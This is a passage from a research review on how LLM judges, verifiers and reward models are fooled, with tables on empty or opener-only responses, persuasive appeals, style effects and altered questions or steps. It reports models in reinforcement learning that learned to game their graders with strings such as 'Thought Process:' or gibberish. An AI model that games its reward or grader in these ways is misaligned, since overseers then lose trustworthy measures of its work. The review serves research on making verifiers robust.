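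| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The first three judges did worse than chance. The others did much better on average, but how often they passed empty responses depended heavily on the dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet passed very few empty responses to general questions but more than a quarter of those to AIME problems. Among the mathematics datasets, by contrast, OpenAI's o1 had its highest rate on grade-school problems and its lowest on the AIME.

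The acceptance rate also depends on the response. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" for 40.1% of questions but the Spanish equivalent for 1.9%. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems and a period on none. Responses outside these ten strings also passed. GPT-4o accepted six close variants of the English openers at average rates from 5.4% on AIME to 26.3% on GSM8K.

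The same judges do well on ordinary responses. Five of the researchers labeled 500 real solutions by hand, and Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with theirs at a κ of 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-72B only on real solutions would have no reason to expect it to pass two-thirds of the empty responses.

These results don't measure whether judges check reasoning steps, because the prompt asked for a comparison of final answers and the responses contained no steps. Whether a judge passes or fails this test therefore doesn't establish whether it would notice an invalid step in a full solution. Comparing two answers is arguably easier than checking steps, so failing the test is only an indirect reason to doubt that a judge can check them.

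The results are also mixed evidence that judges reward surface coherence. A judge that relied on form might pass an opener such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." because it looks like the first line of a solution. GPT-4o's results fit that account, since on GSM8K it accepted this opener for 53.6% of questions and a comma for 0.3%. But a coherence detector should reject a blank space, which isn't fluent, consistent or familiar in form, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one on 57.7% of MATH problems, more often than any of the openers. Nothing in a blank response could explain this, so the cause probably lies in the rest of the input (the question, the reference answer and the instructions).

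### Do judges solve the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes departed from its instructions by solving the question itself and comparing the reference answer with its own result instead of with the response. They hypothesize that large models generally tend to do this. A judge that worked this way would return YES whenever its own answer matched the reference answer, whatever the response contained.

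They proposed this to explain how the false acceptance rate varied with model size. Among Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest rate, but it barely agreed with human labels (κ = 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. By their account, the smallest model matches strings literally, the next two accept loose similarity, the mid-sized ones compare answers properly, and the largest solve the question themselves. This explanation relies on four separate mechanisms, and their experiments bear directly on only the last.

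If large judges solve the question themselves, hiding it should reduce false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on two judges with a prompt that contained only the response and the reference answer. In a separate experiment, they kept the question, had the judge reason in writing before each verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. The table gives average false acceptance rates in percent.

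| Dataset | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and voting | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
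| Average | 66.8 | 11.6 | 50.9 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 40.4 |

Hiding the question from the judge nearly eliminated false acceptance in mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts. Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding it for mathematical tasks but warn that a judge often needs the question to decide whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

Written reasoning and voting lowered the 72B judge's average but more than tripled the 7B judge's. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. With reasoning, the 7B judge passed 87.6% of the empty responses on grade-school problems, 51.6% on MATH and only 4.2% on the AIME. The rate falls as the problems get harder, which makes sense if the judge works out the answer, finds that it matches the reference and returns YES. The 72B judge and both Llama3 judges show the same order when they reason first.

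Two other results don't fit the idea that judges solve the problem themselves. The 72B judge still passed half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning when it couldn't see the question and so couldn't have solved it. And when Llama3-70B gave its verdict immediately, it passed slightly more empty responses on the AIME than on GSM8K, although it could presumably solve far fewer AIME problems without writing out any steps.

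Some judges may pass these responses because they are biased towards answering YES. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, concludes that model-based verifiers are generally biased towards accepting. One LLM verifier in the survey passed 33.6% of wrong responses on a set of MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But the survey also cites a reward model with the opposite bias, AceMath-7B-RM, which passed 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A general bias wouldn't explain why the same judge accepts one empty response and rejects another, so it can only be part of the cause.

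### Training a judge to reject empty openings

Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the fault with extra training data. They started from an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it NO. A typical first sentence says only that the solution will find a mode, a median and an average. None of the ten test responses is among these additions.

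Master-RM consists of two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on the combined 180,000 examples. The table compares them with Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge trained on only the original 160,000.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst | κ with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
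| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

The repair worked on these responses without making the model noticeably worse at judging ordinary ones. It also worked on blank spaces and punctuation, which are unlike the truncated sentences in the training data. But most of the improvement came before the repair. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model as Master-RM-7B, already had an average rate of 1.1%. The 20,000 additions mainly helped on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

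Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore remove most of this weakness, although the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt from the untuned model. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run, but its verdicts on real solutions were evidently good enough to train a judge that is much harder to fool.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested the repair only on fixed responses. Zhao's team did not train a model against Master-RM to see whether the model could find a new weakness. The survey describes a later experiment in which Li's team trained models against a judge. With an unrepaired judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on known triggers prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, but new triggers still fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31%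 of the time.

### Results from other groups

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, independently found the same kind of failure two months before Zhao and colleagues published theirs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a two-stage reward. A rule-based checker compared the answers first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked any the checker rejected. They had fine-tuned this judge to compare answers more accurately.

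After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which graded samples of the model's output as a check, gave lower and lower marks. The model had begun to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. On a second mathematics dataset, the best version of the model from such a run averaged 55.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7% for one trained with the rules alone.

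Before fine-tuning, the 1.5B judge was less accurate but did not lead to a collapse. Fine-tuning therefore made it better on real answers but easier to exploit, the opposite of its effect on Multi-sub RM. The two judges have different training data and base models, and Multi-sub RM returns only YES or NO, while the 1.5B judge reasons in writing first.

Huang and colleagues also tested judges directly, using 471 problems and 13 types of empty or deceptive response. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time, far less often than in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The prompt may explain much of the gap. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues describe a prompt that leaves out the question, includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, and lets the judge reason before its verdict. However, 0.4% is an average over a mixture of symbols, and a judge can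 reject most symbols but regularly accept one.

In the same tests, the most robust judges were two versions of xVerify, a model trained to return a verdict directly. Neither version accepted more than 1.1% on the six types of response for which Huang and colleagues give their main results. When they used the larger version in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that deceptive responses can more easily influence a judge that writes out its reasoning. They may be right, but answering directly isn't enough to protect a judge, because the general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also answered YES or NO at once and still accepted deceptive responses.

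All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open models released in 2026 on the same 471 problems. It used the prompt without the question and one fixed string for each of 14 types of response. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%.

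With the same prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, so leaving out the question doesn't always protect a judge, despite the results on GSM8K and the AIME. The two newer models reject nearly everything in this test, though one has a single severe weakness. Both are Qwen models, and Lyu and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode off, so the results may not hold for other judges from 2026 or for the same models when they reason at length.

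### When training finds the weakness

A judge that accepts an empty response does no harm in training unless the model being trained produces that response. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

If each training step has N responses, a share p of them follow a given pattern, and the judge's false acceptance rate for that pattern is a, then training rewards the pattern an expected Npa times per step.

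In one training run with 256 responses per step, the starting model produced an empty boast about its advanced algorithms 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The boast's exposure, meaning the expected number of accepted responses per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. A second pattern, a bare claim that the answer follows from theorems, had a higher acceptance rate of 90%, but the model produced it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. During training, the model learned to exploit the boast first, despite its lower acceptance rate.

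Of 36 main runs with seven judges, 12 led to exploitation. Consistent with the rule, the first pattern to take over in all 12 was the one with the highest exposure at the start. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took over first in only six of them. All 12 runs used hard problems, on which real attempts seldom earned a reward, so each accepted empty response had a larger effect on the model.

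The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it on examples of the patterns first. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps.

Exposure may also explain why the model that Zhao and colleagues trained ended up writing "Thought Process:" rather than a comma, although their judge accepted both. A model that reasons in writing will sometimes begin with a phrase like that, and if it stops there, the response contains no reasoning. They did not measure how often their model wrote the phrase before training, so this is a guess.

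## Does fluent or persuasive writing win marks for wrong answers?

Most wrong answers come with an explanation. Reading it could help a judge find the mistake in it, but it could also make a wrong answer look right.

Favoring fluent solutions isn't necessarily a flaw in a judge, because valid solutions tend to be fluent. Relying on fluency does harm when right and wrong answers are equally fluent, or when fluency outweighs an error the judge can detect.

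### Grading with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models answer 500 questions from each of four datasets, then asked ten judges whether the answers were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and had no reference answer. They gave their verdicts without reasoning first, replying "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

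The effects were large on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were right. The table gives percentages for four judges, first without the reasoning and then with it. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all answers.

| Judge | Pass rate | False acceptance | False alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
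| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 67 → 55 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 81 → 74 |

All seven smaller judges passed more answers when they saw the reasoning, and Qwen3-8B became much more lenient. Every answer came with reasoning from the same model, so the mere presence of reasoning did not indicate which answers were right.

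In Tu and colleagues' tests, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw the reasoning, and only slightly. They conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy did rise from 75.8% to 84.0%. But three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its accuracy just by rejecting more answers. With the reasoning, Claude rejected 44% of the right answers, and its balanced accuracy fell.

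The strong judges may have been reacting to expressions of doubt. In one example, Qwen3-8B writes that some sources say Toyota first came to the United States in 1957, which is correct, but it answers 1958. A judge that must be sure before it passes an answer could reject this one for its hesitation without finding an error.

The strong judges did much worse on reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the same kind of question correctly. Seeing this reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate when judging its own answers rose from 18% to 94%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They did not test which features of the text made the difference, but the result shows that how well a judge rejects wrong answers can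 depend heavily on which model wrote the reasoning.

Reasoning about factual questions consists largely of recalled claims, which a judge can't check by reading if it doesn't know the facts. Mathematics is a better test of step checking because a judge can check the steps from the written solution. Tu and colleagues collected 70 right and 70 wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from MATH. The table shows how many of the wrong solutions each judge passed.

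| Judge | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 |

The two Qwen judges passed most of the wrong solutions once they could read the steps, although the steps should have made the errors easier to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with the steps but still passed more than half of the wrong solutions. GPT-4o did far better than the other judges, with or without the steps. All the judges might have done better if they had been able to work through each solution before giving a verdict.

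### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out which qualities of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues inserted a few true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions. In a second version, one of the facts was false. The table gives pass rates in percent with the sentences at the start of the reasoning. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

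| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | With true insert | With one false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Tu and colleagues describe the true insert as a test of fluency, but the inserted sentences are themselves fluent and instead damage the coherence of the whole text. They don't change the answer or any step that leads to it. Yet they erased the entire increase in Qwen3-8B's pass rate that the reasoning had produced, and they affected the stronger judges even more. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98% of the right answers, and GPT-4o at least 59%.

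This is good evidence that coherence affects judges' verdicts independently of whether the reasoning is valid. A judge that takes a stray remark about astronomy as a sign that the model malfunctioned is still judging the text's surface, even if that inference is reasonable.

Making one fact false had little further effect. More false facts lowered most pass rates again, but not steadily. GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 7.8% and then rose to 23.4% with the version meant to be entirely false. As printed, that version still correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean, so the experiment is weaker evidence about factuality than about coherence.

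### Appeals to the judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested text that, unlike natural reasoning, is written to win over a grader. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks. Fourteen judges scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without added sentences meant to persuade them.

The table describes the seven kinds of persuasion and their effect on four of the judges: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Four judges and six benchmarks give 24 combinations for each kind. The paper averages only the combinations in which the score rose, but the table's last column averages all 24.

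| Kind | What the added text appeals to | Average change where the score rose | Average change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's own earlier verdicts | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The effort that went into the solution | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge's role as a logical model | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Approval by an expert | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's intelligence | +1.21% | +0.4% |
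| Majority | Widespread agreement | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Difficult circumstances | +0.89% | −1.0% |

The largest increase among these judges was 8.0%, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose average score on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to pity lowered the score in 17 of the 24 combinations, and GPT-4o gave lower scores on every benchmark to solutions that claimed majority support. Some small models were much easier to sway. An appeal to authority raised Llama-3.2-1B's average score on one benchmark by 53%.

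These effects are small for the larger judges. A gain of 3.2% on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. The study has no control with neutral sentences of the same length, so some of the change may come from adding any text. Emphasis within a solution may matter even less, since adding words such as "clearly" has almost no effect on PRM scores.

Even before any persuasion, the four judges gave these solutions, which were supposed to be wrong, average scores between 2.6 and 4.4, mostly between 3 and 4.

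Partial credit explains some of this. Each judge was prompted to give a single score covering correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, so a clear and complete solution with an arithmetic slip deserves some marks. If the four criteria counted equally, a solution with no marks for correctness and full marks for the rest would score 3.75. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was higher than that on all six benchmarks, so on this weighting it must have given some marks for correctness. Those marks may have been fair if the solutions were mostly sound, or the judge may have missed the errors. Scores for the same work also varied widely between judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the MATH solutions 4.20 on average and GPT-4o gave them 2.92, a gap many times larger than any effect of persuasion on either judge.

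The data don't show how much of each score was partial credit. A pass-or-fail question about correctness would have given a clearer answer. Human reviewers checked the solutions only for coherence and safety, so a few may not contain the intended error.

### Length, confidence and tone

Length is the most studied feature of style, and some models favor longer text while others favor shorter. *CoLD* (2025) found that PRMs tend to score longer steps higher, even when the meaning and logic are the same. *LUCID* (2026) found the opposite in GPT-5-mini. The share of steps it rated as correct was about 30 percentage points too low for steps longer than 200 characters, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter ones. Part of that gap exists because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where the model was harsher anyway. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge preferred padded answers,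 a Claude judge preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

A preference for brevity can also favor wrong answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics in *One Bias After Another*. Several of the newer models were worse at choosing a correct solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was padded to almost three times its original length. An older model built on DeBERTa favored longer solutions. Developers had trained the newer models on data meant to remove that preference, and apparently overcorrected.

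*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found a similar pattern in five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges compared two correct answers, one clearer than the other. Padding the less clear answer changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while padding the clearer one changed 10 to 19.

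Fein and colleagues found that expressions of confidence affected all five reward models they tested. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version is more honest.

Recent LLM judges seem less sensitive to confidence. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired wrong answers in an attractive style with right answers in a plain or hesitant one. The table shows how often, in percent, each of three judges chose the right answer.

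| Style of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Professional formatting (mathematics) | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Invented citations and scholarly jargon | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |

The paper doesn't report accuracy on the same pairs without these changes, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with style. But Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% when the prompt warned it about appeals to authority. It could therefore pick the right answer in many of the pairs it had misjudged, and the scholarly presentation probably caused those errors.

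In contrast, the five 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues chose an answer less often when it had an invented citation. That study added a single citation, sometimes an implausible one, whereas Yin and colleagues rewrote the whole answer in an academic style. This difference may explain the conflicting results, but neither study tests whether it does.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the 2026 judges. When the better of two correct answers was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the share of verdicts in its favor fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. This shows that presentation can strongly affect a comparison, but not that it wins marks for wrong answers, since both answers were correct. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to mark them down.

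The same judges appeared to do much better when Lukassen and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but kept its conclusion. The judges switched to the other answer in 89% to 97% of cases, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 62%. However, the nonsense was extreme. In one example, the price of a magazine depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A judge that only checked for coherence would reject that as readily as one that verified each step, so the test can't distinguish between them.

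Correct mathematics in poor English is a more useful test, because a judge should mark it down only if it rewards surface coherence. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote correct answers with grammatical errors, slang or non-native phrasing, and told two judges to ignore style. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B took off at most 0.4 points out of 10 on 20 mathematics questions, but up to 1.9 on essays. The mathematics result is weak evidence that the judges check reasoning, since both gave nearly full marks to most of those answers and might have done the same for wrong ones.

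### When an explanation outweighs a visible error

None of these experiments shows that a judge noticed an error and then passed the answer because of how it was written. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though its questions are about images. Fourteen judges rated 96 wrong and 84 right answers on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They rated each answer first on its own and then with an explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini.

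On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when there was a plain one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues use two quantities from signal detection theory to separate a change in ability from a change in leniency:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, R is its false alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a more lenient judge. With the average rates above, d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges became more lenient without becoming clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

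Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had earlier called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added. Adding generic text with no specific support for the answer had the same effect on only 10%, which gives an idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons. Subtracting that 10% leaves roughly a quarter of these answers for which the plausible explanation was enough to overturn a confident and correct verdict.

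Rhetoric did not add to this effect. Explanations that used one of 41 persuasion techniques lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for plain explanations, and the most rhetorical techniques worked no better than the least rhetorical. This fits the modest gains that Hwang and colleagues measured. Judges seem to respond to coherent support for the specific answer, since explanations borrowed from other questions made all 14 judges stricter.

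Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Across the whole group, accuracy barely reflected the problem. It fell by less than two percentage points because the judges also accepted more right answers, which nearly offset the extra wrong ones they accepted.

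## How do scores change when the question or the steps are altered?

Adding an explanation changes many verdicts but doesn't show which parts of a solution an evaluator responds to. To find out, researchers have altered one part at a time and scored the solution again. Xu and colleagues did this with four reward models in February 2025 and concluded that such models identify "consistency, not causality".

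### Removing or replacing the question

The four models were two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM from the RLHFlow project, both built on Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues removed the question, swapped it for another from the same dataset, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

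Their first measure was the absolute change in score, |r − r*|, where r is the score before the edit and r* the score after. They plotted this for the smaller Skywork PRM on four mathematics datasets, with 32 solutions to each question. Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest of the three, especially on grade-school problems. Among the cuts, leaving only the final answer changed the scores most.

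The second measure was best-of-N accuracy, averaged over four datasets. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the Skywork PRM and from Llama-3.2-1B for the RLHFlow models. The table gives percentages.

| What the reward model receives | Skywork PRM (1.5B), best of 16 | RLHFlow ORM, best of 8 | RLHFlow PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
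| Full solution, no question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, first half of steps cut | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question, second half of steps cut | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the question lowered the Skywork PRM's result by only 0.4 points, but this PRM had added only 2.1 points with the question included. The RLHFlow ORM lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had added, and the RLHFlow PRM lost 1.9 of its 8.2. These losses were 19%, 29% and 23% of the three models' original gains, respectively.

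The Skywork figure is also noisy. Removing the question led to a drop of 0.9 points with 4 samples and 0.2 with 8. On the MATH problems, the PRM did slightly better at all three sample sizes without the question, probably by chance. Overall, the question has some effect on these models' choices, but most of their benefit doesn't depend on it.

That is weaker evidence against step checking than it seems, because solutions often restate the question. The line "16/64 = 1/4, dividing both by 16" contains the whole problem, and a step verifier could approve it without seeing the question. The verifier would be wrong only if the solution misstated the question, for example if the fraction was really 16/68. So a model that checked whether each step follows from the earlier ones would also give mostly the same scores if the question were removed.

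The drop in accuracy with the wrong question is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that reward models prioritize consistency, but a model that checked every step would show the same drop. It should reject every solution, because none answers the question the model was given, and it would then have no basis for choosing among them. Its accuracy should fall to about the level without a reward model, which was 24.8%. The two RLHFlow models fell to roughly that level, at 24.0% and 23.2%.

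The smaller Skywork PRM, by contrast, kept about half of its benefit when given the wrong question, so it must have ranked the solutions partly on their text, regardless of the question. The 7B version kept none of its benefit, with accuracies between 63.5% and 64.7%.

In the plots, changing the numbers in the question moved the smaller PRM's scores more than replacing the question entirely. This is harder to reconcile with verification, because both edits make a correct solution wrong for the question, and a verifier should penalize the solution at least as heavily when it is unrelated to the question. The PRM may be responding to conflicting values. If the question gives a distance of 8 miles and the first step uses 3, the contradiction is obvious, whereas a question about ropes has no distance to contradict.

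Removing steps is a weaker test of whether the models check them, because a model that does check steps should change its scores when they are missing. But the RLHFlow ORM does not judge only the final answer, since it kept three-quarters of its benefit when the second half of each solution was removed. It could evidently predict success from the early steps.

The study shows that these models respond to consistency. It can't show that they ignore validity, because none of the six edits put an invalid step into an otherwise consistent solution.

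### Scoring a medical case against the wrong patient

Medicine is a harder test of whether an evaluator uses the question, because a step can be sound for one patient and dangerous for another. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses medical questions whose descriptions are about six times as long as those in PRMBench. Language models inserted 14 types of error into correct reasoning, such as ignoring a patient's circumstances or inventing a test result, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B-based PRM on separate examples made the same way.

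To test how much this PRM relied on the question, they replaced each question with another from the same source, matched for length, and kept the reasoning the same. Across 113,610 steps, 96.7% of the PRM's verdicts did not change, and its scores moved by an average of only 0.04. For the 1,261 steps whose planted error was a failure to consider the patient's context, 96.6% of the verdicts did not change.

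A verifier should have changed many more verdicts, since correct reasoning about one patient is mostly wrong for another. Yet this PRM has a PRMScore of 86.6 on the benchmark, compared with 75.4 for the best of 20 prompted models. It must be getting most of its information from the reasoning itself.

Some of that information may be in the wording of the planted errors. The researchers trained a simple classifier on weighted word counts from single steps, without the question or the neighboring steps, and matched right and wrong steps for length and position. The classifier ranked a right step above a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A PRM trained on errors from the same source could learn the same cues. This result doesn't prove that the PRM did so, and the reasoning also repeats many of the patient's details. Still, a high score on planted errors doesn't guarantee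 that a PRM compares the steps with the case.

### Rewording the steps or breaking the logic

*Reward Under Attack* (March 2026) tests a fuller set of edits. GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, and two 7B PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, scored the original and altered versions. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people inspected the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard deviations in brackets.

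| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make them terser | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Swap the question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
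| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Both PRMs' scores barely changed under the first four edits, which preserve the logic. The changes varied widely under the last three, which break it.

The averages fit poorly with the paper's description. The text says that the Skywork PRM reliably penalized swapped questions, with its score changes peaking at a fall of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's scores mostly stayed the same. But the Qwen PRM's scores fell further on average. A fall of 0.8 also can't have been typical for the Skywork PRM. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of values at least d below the mean is at most σ² / (σ² + d²). The Skywork PRM's mean change was −0.20, with σ = 0.25, so at most 20% of its scores can have fallen by 0.7 or more (d = 0.5).

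The paper is also inconsistent about how the Qwen PRM handles false assumptions. A caption describes the PRM as missing them, although its average score fell by 0.78. According to the text, scores fell sharply in one group and hardly changed in another, which fits that average if the PRM detected roughly four in five false assumptions.

The researchers conclude that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots, but if the averages are right, the Qwen PRM only reacted more strongly to all three kinds of broken logic. In either case, the PRMs differ, and each still gives some broken solutions high scores.

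Part of the difference may come from how the study combined step scores, since it used the lowest score for the Qwen PRM and the last score for the Skywork PRM. What the two models learned to predict may also matter. In one example of a false assumption, the solution suddenly assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20. A strict verifier should flag that sentence, but a model that forecasts the final answer need not, because the calculation hasn't changed. The Skywork PRM, which the researchers describe as estimating the chance of success, lowered its score by only 0.15, while the Qwen PRM, trained to locate errors, lowered its score by 0.78.

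Both PRMs' scores again changed more when the numbers were altered than when the question was swapped for an unrelated one, as Xu and colleagues found for the smaller Skywork PRM. The gap is large for the Qwen PRM. Altering the numbers lowered its scores by 0.85 on average, and since its scores can't fall below zero, the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the question swap used the same solutions, they still averaged at least 0.53 when paired with a question they didn't answer.

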